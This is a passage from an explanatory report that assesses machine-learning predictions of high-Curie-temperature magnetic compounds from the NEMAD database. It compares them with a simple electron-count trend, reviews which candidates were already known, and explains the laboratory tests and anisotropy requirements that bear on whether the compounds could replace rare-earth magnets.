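The thermoelectrics study that measured Co₂NbAl also measured two relatives with titanium and vanadium. Together with the compounds above, they cover most of the range:

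| Compound | Outer electrons | Expected moment | Measured Curie temperature (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co₂TiAl | 25 | 1 | 133 |
| Co₂VAl | 26 | 2 | 337 |
| Co₂MnAl | 28 | 4 | 693 |
| Co₂MnGa | 28 | 4 | 694 |
| Co₂MnGe | 29 | 5 | 905 |
| Co₂MnSi | 29 | 5 | 985 |
| Co₂FeSi | 30 | 6 | 1,045 |

A straight line fitted to these seven is approximately

Curie temperature = 190 K × m − 50 K

Co₂NbAl has 26 outer electrons, so its expected moment is 2 and the line gives 330 K. This estimate, which needs only a periodic table and some arithmetic, is 63 K too low, a much smaller error than any of the three models made.

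The comparison favours the line a little, because the line applies to only one family of compounds, while the NEMAD models also have to handle oxides, nitrides and other compounds. The line also fails where the electron count gives the wrong moment. Co₂NbSn has 27 outer electrons, which would mean a moment of 3 and a Curie temperature of 520 K, over 400 K too high. Still, someone who knew the family would have doubted a prediction of 609 K for Co₂NbAl, let alone 770 K.

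Co₂TaAl is doubtful for the same reason. Tantalum is directly below niobium in the periodic table, so the compound also has 26 outer electrons, and the line again gives 330 K. The models gave between 516 K and 729 K. Ames Lab's *Discovery of new high Curie temperature ferromagnets from database analysis* (2021) reports a measured Curie temperature of 300 K for TaCo₂Ga, which differs only in having gallium in place of aluminium. In the manganese compounds, that swap changes the Curie temperature by 1 K. Co₂TaAl's Curie temperature is therefore probably well below the 500 K threshold.

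Predicted Curie temperatures can be checked more carefully without making a sample. *High-throughput computational screening of Heusler compounds with phonon considerations* (2025) calculated Curie temperatures for Heusler compounds from quantum mechanics and mean-field theory. Mean-field theory overestimates them, so the study multiplied its most detailed results by 0.85, which made them accurate enough for screening. Such a calculation would be a useful check on Heusler compounds on a shortlist because it doesn't depend on which compounds NEMAD contains.

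### What "new" can mean

Itani and colleagues wrote on their poster that they had "identified new materials". A compound might count as new because it is missing from NEMAD, because nobody has measured its magnetism, or because nobody has ever made it. The screening checked only the first of these, but news readers will usually take "previously unknown" to mean that nobody has ever made the compound.

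Many compounds pass the stricter test of being magnetically unexplored. *Magnetic Structures Database from Symmetry-aided High-Throughput Calculations* calculated magnetic structures for about 5,050 compounds from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. For more than 4,600 of them, the experimental collection MAGNDATA has no measured magnetic structure. Some of those compounds must still have a published Curie temperature, which is far easier to measure than the direction of every atom's magnetic moment. But the figure gives some idea of how much magnetism remains unexplored in known crystals.

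Ames Lab describes a search that found new magnets among compounds that were already known. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, compiled the Curie and Néel temperatures of known cobalt compounds and looked for crystal structures in which every compound with known magnetic behaviour was a ferromagnet. They then picked compounds with those structures whose magnetic properties were unknown, and measured them. Two were ferromagnets, TaCo₂Ga at 300 K and La₆Co₁₃Bi at 550 K.

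At least some of the compounds aren't new in the fullest sense, because people have already made them. A listing in the Materials Project doesn't show that a compound has been made, since quantum-mechanical calculations need only a proposed crystal structure. But seven of the compounds have measured Curie temperatures, and other researchers have deposited Co₂FeAl as thin films. When Ahmed and colleagues determined the crystal structure of Co₂MnSi, they could compare it with several earlier determinations in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database.

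At least seven of the 22 named candidates, about a third, were therefore not "previously unknown." Those seven are 11% of the full list of 62, and the true share is higher if any of the other 55 also have published measurements. The same seven were not "unrecognized" either, because researchers had already measured their Curie temperatures, six of which were above 500 K.

The 25 candidates in the 2025 version may have the same problem, depending partly on how the team compared formulas. If the comparison worked, the team may have removed the best-known compounds as the database grew. But if it treated a formula with its elements in a different order as a new compound, adding papers would not have removed them. Searching the literature for each candidate under its usual formula would show which already have a measured Curie temperature.

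## What laboratory tests exist and what a useful magnet would need

Nobody seems to have made or measured a compound because it was on the team's list. In the 2024 version, Itani and colleagues described the candidates as "yet to be verified by experiments", and the university mentioned no samples in its release a year later. Searches of arXiv and the wider web on 6 December 2026 found no later synthesis or measurement by the New Hampshire group or anyone else. Those searches did not cover news archives, and laboratories often don't publish failed attempts.

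The seven listed compounds with known Curie temperatures don't change this, because physicists measured them before the list existed.

Later work with NEMAD has remained computational. Burganova and colleagues trained new prediction models on it, as did Schoener and colleagues. *High-throughput Discovery of Magnetic Rare Earth Transition Metal Alloys* (Tao, Ridwan and colleagues, 2026) cites NEMAD as background to a separate search, which generated about 240,000 crystal structures and identified 344 candidate magnets, also by calculation.

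### From a formula to a measured magnet

Testing a candidate takes several steps, and each can rule out something different.

| Step | Result that would count against the candidate |
|---|---|
| Make a sample | The elements form a mixture of other compounds |
| X-ray diffraction | The crystal structure differs from the one in the Materials Project |
| Magnetization at rising temperature | The sample is not ferromagnetic, or loses its order below 500 K |
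| Anisotropy | The magnetization turns easily, so the compound can't make a strong permanent magnet |
| Coercivity | Even a carefully processed sample demagnetizes in a weak field |

For a metallic compound, the first step is usually to melt the elements together under argon and then anneal the ingot, keeping it hot for days so that the atoms can move into their proper positions. This can fail even when the compound is stable according to calculations. R&D World reported that Stefano Sanvito, a physicist at Trinity College Dublin, spent years trying to make four compounds that a computer search had picked out, and succeeded with two.

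Annealing can only produce an ordered crystal within a certain range of temperatures. If the metal is too cold, its atoms hardly move. If it is too hot, the elements prefer to share sites at random. Antropov, Pradhan and Belashchenko (2026), in *Reliability of AI/ML Computational Searches for Magnetic Materials*, propose a quick way to check whether any usable range exists:

S = (T_od − T_Tam) / T_m

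Here T_od is the temperature below which the ordered arrangement is favoured, and T_m is the melting point. T_Tam is the Tammann temperature, roughly half to two thirds of T_m, above which atoms in a solid move fairly freely. If S is positive, a chemist can anneal between T_Tam and T_od. If S is negative, the atoms stop moving freely before the ordered arrangement becomes favourable.

Antropov and colleagues applied the test to Fe₃CoB₂, which an earlier machine-learning search had proposed as a rare-earth-free magnet. They calculated that putting the iron and cobalt atoms in order lowers the energy by only about 5 thousandths of an electronvolt per magnetic atom. Mean-field theory then gives

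T_od = 2 × 0.005 eV / k ≈ 116 K

The alloy melts at around 1,500 K, so its atoms stop moving between 750 K and 1,000 K, and S is between −0.4 and −0.6. No heat treatment will produce the ordered compound, although it has a lower energy than the disordered alloy at absolute zero.

Some of the New Hampshire candidates could have a milder form of this problem. The Materials Project entry for GaFe₂Co₄Si puts gallium and silicon on separate sites because the calculation needs a definite atom at every position. In a real sample, the two elements would probably mix across those sites. This may have little effect on the Curie temperature, since neither element is magnetic. The effect could be larger in Fe₃Co₃Si₂ if iron and cobalt swapped sites.

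X-ray diffraction shows what the chemist has actually made. Planes of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ that satisfy

λ = 2d sin θ

so every crystal structure produces its own pattern of peaks. Extra peaks reveal other compounds in the sample. Telling manganese, iron and cobalt apart reliably takes neutrons as well.

To test the models' main prediction, the Curie temperature, the experimenter heats the sample in a weak magnetic field and looks for a steep fall in its magnetization. Impurities can make the result misleading. Metallic iron, for example, stays magnetic up to 1,043 K, and someone could mistake the signal from a trace of it for that of the compound. The compound can also break down on heating, so the experimenter should check that the curve looks the same when the sample cools.

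Ames National Laboratory's *New iron-based ferromagnet CexZr1-xFe3* combines these steps to test an alloy of cerium, zirconium and iron. Electron microscopy showed that more than 90% of the sample was a single phase, and the X-ray pattern confirmed a hexagonal structure. The researchers then heated the sample on a sensitive balance near a magnet. A ferromagnet's apparent weight changes as it loses its magnetic order, and this change gave a Curie temperature of about 550 K.

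Measuring anisotropy takes more effort, because it needs a single crystal or a powder whose grains all point the same way. The experimenter magnetizes the sample along its preferred direction and then across it. The field needed to turn the magnetization fully across is the anisotropy field, which is generally the upper limit on coercivity. A material with low anisotropy therefore can't make a strong permanent magnet, however well it is processed. Low coercivity in a first sample is much weaker evidence against a material, since the grains may just be the wrong size.

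### Choosing which candidates to test

A laboratory with time for a few samples could start where the models disagree. Antropov and colleagues suggest measuring the disagreement between M models by the variance of their predictions:

σ² = (1/M) × Σ (prediction − average prediction)²

If models that are equally accurate on known compounds make very different predictions for a new one, the training data probably contain little information about compounds of that kind. Some of the disagreement can also come from differences between the algorithms.

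Among the 22 ferromagnets in the main text of the 2024 version, the three predicted Curie temperatures differ most for Co₂MnSi, with a spread of 134 K. The spread is 87 K for Co₂TaAl, 77 K for Co₂NbAl and below 70 K for the other 19. All three models overestimated Co₂NbAl by more than 200 K, and Co₂TaAl is doubtful for the same reasons, so the two weakest Heusler predictions do have large spreads. But by this measure Co₂MnSi is more doubtful than either, even though it stays ferromagnetic to nearly 1,000 K.

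Agreement between the models' predictions is less informative than disagreement, because models trained on the same database can share its errors. BaFe₂O₄ would be a good compound to test early because its predictions differ by less than 1 K, even though the models are less accurate for oxides.

To learn how accurate the list is as a whole, a laboratory would have to test randomly chosen compounds, not just the ones most likely to succeed. Testing even ten would help: if nine stayed ferromagnetic above 500 K, the share of the whole list that does so would probably be between 55% and almost 100%.

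### Predictions that reached the laboratory

Other groups have carried out such tests on their own predictions.

| Compound | Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| TaCo₂Ga | ferromagnetic | ferromagnetic up to 300 K |
| La₆Co₁₃Bi | ferromagnetic | ferromagnetic up to 550 K |
| Nd₂Co₃ | ferromagnetic | ferromagnetic |
| Two (Zr,Ce)Fe₂ alloys | Curie temperatures, values not announced | "successful", values not announced |
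| Co₂MnTi | Curie temperature of 940 K | 938 K |

The first three come from the cobalt search in *Statistics on magnetic properties of Co compounds* (Byland, Shi and colleagues, 2022). The team searched more than 13,000 compounds, each at least a third cobalt, and confirmed its three choices with quantum-mechanical calculations and measurements. The method predicts whether a compound is ferromagnetic but not the temperature at which it stops being ferromagnetic, so there are no predicted temperatures to compare with the 300 K and 550 K that Ames Lab reports. Only La₆Co₁₃Bi would have met the New Hampshire team's threshold.

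Byland and colleagues also looked for known ferromagnets whose anisotropy nobody had measured. They made one, Co₂Mg, and found that at room temperature its magnetization aligns most easily along a single axis, as a permanent magnet's must. Searching known ferromagnets for useful magnets can therefore find something that a search for high Curie temperatures would miss.

The test at Ames National Laboratory is closer to what the NEMAD candidates need, because its model predicted Curie temperatures. Singh, Del Rose and colleagues describe choosing two compositions in which cerium replaces part of the zirconium in ZrFe₂ in *Physics-informed machine learning prediction of Curie temperature of rare-earth magnetic materials*. Team members Tyler Del Rose and Andriy Palasyuk made the alloys, and Ames Lab says the model successfully predicted their Curie temperatures. Neither account gives figures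 that show the size of the error. Abedi Orang and colleagues put the model's average error at 59 K, about the same as for the NEMAD models. The 550 K measured for the other cerium-zirconium-iron alloy doesn't show how accurate these predictions were, because that alloy has three iron atoms per formula instead of two.

The test was also fairly easy, because ZrFe₂ and CeFe₂ were both well-known ferromagnets and the model only had to estimate values for mixtures of the two.

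Co₂MnTi is one of the two compounds that Sanvito managed to make. According to Tao and colleagues, the search that led to it covered more than 236,000 possible Heusler compounds and found 20 stable magnetic ones. The researchers predicted its Curie temperature by comparing it with similar magnets whose Curie temperatures had been measured. The prediction was off by 2 K, which must be partly luck, since two measurements of the same composition often differ by more than that. But Curie temperatures in this family are predictable. Co₂MnTi has 29 outer electrons, and the straight line fitted earlier to seven other cobalt-based Heusler compounds gives it a Curie temperature of 900 K.

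These results make it likely that many of the cobalt-based Heusler candidates would pass the temperature test. They provide much less evidence about the nitrides, the phosphide and the oxides, for which a pass would be more informative.

### Could the candidates replace rare-earth magnets?

The university's release suggests that the research could reduce dependence on rare earths. In it, Potier quotes Zang as "optimistic" that the database and improving AI will make sustainable alternatives achievable. That optimism is about the method. Neither Zang nor Itani says in the release that any of the 25 compounds could be such an alternative, though a reader could easily infer it.

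A high Curie temperature is the easiest requirement to meet. According to *Itinerant-localized dichotomy in magnetic anisotropic properties of U-based ferromagnets*, a good permanent magnet needs a Curie temperature of at least 400 K, a magnetization of around 1 million amperes per metre (MA/m) and an anisotropy of about 4 million joules per cubic metre (MJ/m³). The neodymium compound Nd₂Fe₁₄B, the basis of the strongest commercial magnets, has a Curie temperature of 588 K. XGBoost predicted a higher Curie temperature for each of the 22 ferromagnets.

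Physicists often summarize a compound's suitability in a hardness parameter,

κ = √(K₁ / μ₀Mₛ²)

where K₁ is the anisotropy, Mₛ is the magnetization when all the moments line up, and μ₀ is a constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷ in standard units. For Nd₂Fe₁₄B, the same paper gives K₁ = 4.9 MJ/m³ and Mₛ = 1.28 MA/m. Then

μ₀Mₛ² = 4π × 10⁻⁷ × (1.28 × 10⁶)² = 2.06 MJ/m³

κ = √(4.9 / 2.06) = 1.54

A magnet's own poles create a field inside it that opposes its magnetization, and κ compares the anisotropy with that field. At κ = 1, the anisotropy field is twice the strongest opposing field the poles can produce. Magnets need this margin because in practice their coercivity reaches only a fraction of the anisotropy field. *Ab Initio Magnetic Properties of Rare-Earth Lean Nd-based Hard Magnets* (2023) calls a material hard if κ is above 1, semi-hard between 0.1 and 1, and soft below 0.1.

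The next table compares three well-known magnetic materials. The values for the first two come from *Tuning magnetocrystalline anisotropy by cobalt alloying in hexagonal Fe3Ge1*, which gives a slightly lower anisotropy for Nd₂Fe₁₄B. The values for iron are standard reference values. The last column gives the theoretical limit on the energy product, (μ₀Mₛ)² / 4μ₀, which does not depend on anisotropy. The energy product measures how much magnetic energy a given volume of magnet can supply.

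| Material | Curie temperature | μ₀Mₛ | K₁ | κ | Limit on energy product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nd₂Fe₁₄B | 588 K | 1.6 T | 4.3 MJ/m³ | 1.45 | 509 kJ/m³ |
| Barium ferrite | 740 K | 0.48 T | 0.33 MJ/m³ | 1.34 | 46 kJ/m³ |
| Iron | 1,043 K | 2.15 T | 0.05 MJ/m³ | 0.12 | 920 kJ/m³ |

The order by Curie temperature is the reverse of the order by hardness. Iron has the highest Curie temperature and the strongest magnetization, but it demagnetizes too easily to compete as a permanent magnet. Barium ferrite, the cheap ceramic in many refrigerator magnets, is nearly as hard as the neodymium compound but much weaker. Commercial magnets come reasonably close to these limits. *Exploring Sintered Fe-(Ce, Nd)-B with High Degree of Cerium Substitution* gives 240 to 415 kJ/m³ for neodymium magnets and at most 33 kJ/m³ for ferrites.

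*The Possibility of New Complex Magnet Materials* goes further and argues that the Curie temperature may not be a critical first criterion. A search could start with magnetization instead, since a compound calculated to exceed 2.5 T probably has strong exchange and therefore a high Curie temperature. That advice is for people seeking a magnet stronger than any existing one. In a search like the New Hampshire team's, anisotropy is the practical difficulty because it is much harder to predict than the Curie temperature and NEMAD has no field for it.

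### Why cubic crystals usually fall short

Crystal symmetry is a more basic obstacle for most of the ferromagnetic candidates. At least the ten simple cobalt-based Heusler compounds ideally form cubic crystals, whose three main axes are equivalent.

Suppose the magnetization points in a direction whose components along the three axes are a, b and c, with a² + b² + c² = 1. In a crystal with one special axis, the main part of the anisotropy energy is proportional to the square of one component, so turning the magnetization away from that axis costs energy. In a cubic crystal, all three squares must have the same coefficient. The energy is then

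K × (a² + b² + c²) = K

which is the same in every direction. The largest term has cancelled out. What remains is a smaller term,

K₁ × (a²b² + b²c² + c²a²)

and in compounds without rare earths it is usually tiny. Iron's 0.05 MJ/m³ is an example.

Co₂MnSi illustrates the likely size of the shortfall. Its moment of about 5 Bohr magnetons per formula unit, in a volume of about 45 cubic ångströms, gives a magnetization of 1.03 MA/m. To reach κ = 1, it would need an anisotropy of about 1.3 MJ/m³, about 26 times that of iron.

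Groups looking specifically for permanent magnets therefore discard cubic crystals early. *A high-throughput and data-mining approach to predict new rare-earth free permanent magnets* (2019) kept only tetragonal and hexagonal crystals, which have a single special axis, and ended with fewer than 60 compounds to examine in detail. A follow-up, *Data-driven design of a new class of rare-earth free permanent magnets* (2021), explains that none of the compounds picked in that search was a practical replacement, because all contained expensive elements such as platinum.

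A Heusler crystal can avoid the problem if it stretches or shrinks along one axis. *Exploration of all-3d Heusler alloys for permanent magnets* (2022) reports κ values close to 1 for several such compounds, including Fe₂NiZn and Fe₂NiTi. None of these compounds is among the 22, and their κ values were also calculated rather than measured.

Of the 22, the lithium-iron phosphide Li₂Fe₁₂P₇ may be the most interesting as a permanent magnet. It contains no rare earth, cobalt or precious metal, and phosphides with these proportions usually form hexagonal crystals. The models predict a Curie temperature between 643 K and 734 K. It is not yet known whether the compound has a useful anisotropy, but a calculation could give a first answer before anyone makes a sample.

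Such calculations can also overestimate how promising a compound is. Antropov and colleagues searched a large computational database for rare-earth-free compounds with an anisotropy above 1 MJ/m³, a Curie temperature above 600 K and a magnetization above 1 T. They found twelve that came close, but none remained a candidate when they repeated the calculations with the elements partly mixed, as they would be in a real alloy.

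Disorder doesn't always ruin a magnet, though. *C16 Phase High Entropy Borides With High Magnetic Anisotropy* reports thin films of a boride in which iron, cobalt, nickel and manganese share the metal sites. The researchers reached a coercivity of 720 oersteds at room temperature by varying the proportions of these metals, and their calculations that accounted for the disorder gave an anisotropy of up to 1 MJ/m³. That is promising for a material without rare earths, but neodymium magnets typically have coercivities above 10,000 oersteds.

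Supply is also a problem because 16 of the 22 candidates contain cobalt, which Ames Lab counts among the critical materials that researchers want to use less of. Using these compounds to avoid neodymium would mean relying on another scarce metal.

A new magnet could be useful without matching neodymium magnets. *MFe6 X4 system* describes a wide gap in price and performance between ferrites and rare-earth magnets, and a material in between could replace rare-earth magnets in some applications where no cheaper magnet is now suitable. It would still need far more anisotropy than an ordinary cubic compound has.

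### Soft magnets and other uses

A candidate that fails as a permanent magnet could still be useful, although it would not replace the neodymium magnets in a motor. Low anisotropy is an advantage in a soft magnet, which has to reverse its magnetization many times a second without wasting much energy. Transformers, inductors and the cores of electric motors use soft magnets, and a high Curie temperature helps these magnets work when hot. Cobalt-based Heusler compounds also interest physicists who build spintronic devices.

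Mahata and Priefer used NEMAD for a search of this kind. They generated 20,000 mixtures of iron, cobalt, nickel, manganese, aluminium and silicon and predicted a Curie temperature and a coercivity for each. Eleven had a predicted Curie temperature above 1,000 K and a predicted coercivity below 100 oersteds.

They then applied a stricter rule that allowed for the models' errors. A mixture passed only if the low end of its Curie temperature range and the high end of its coercivity range both met the thresholds, and it was similar enough to the training data. None of the eleven passed. When the Curie threshold was lowered to 600 K, 127 of the 20,000 mixtures passed, but none passed at 700 K. The top-ranked mixture, about half iron and a quarter cobalt, has a predicted Curie temperature of 940 K, and the low end of its range is 663 K.

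The New Hampshire team chose its shortlist from single predictions, without such a margin. If we subtract Mahata and Priefer's 277 K from XGBoost's predictions, only nine of the 22 ferromagnets stay above 500 K: eight Heusler compounds and the carbide AlFe₃C. This test is harsh because the margin comes from a different model with larger errors, but it shows which candidates have predictions furthest above 500 K.

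A soft-magnet search based on chemical formulas is weakest at predicting coercivity, because a formula leaves out grain size and defects. Mahata and Priefer's range for coercivity therefore runs from one-sixteenth of the predicted value to 16 times that value. Their model's predictions also seem to depend partly on which family a material belongs to, such as the neodymium or samarium magnets, rather than on what makes a magnet resist reversal. They did not make any of the 127 mixtures, and their search left out electrical resistivity, energy losses and ductility, which all matter in a transformer or motor.

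Narrower projects have gone further and tested their models' predictions. Mahata and Priefer cite a 2024 study in which Milyutin and colleagues trained a coercivity model on only 122 records of iron-silicon-aluminium alloys, then tested five of its candidates in the laboratory. Mahata and Priefer also cite a 2025 study in which Nachnani and colleagues included heat treatment, which NEMAD doesn't record, among their model's inputs and tested the alloys it recommended.
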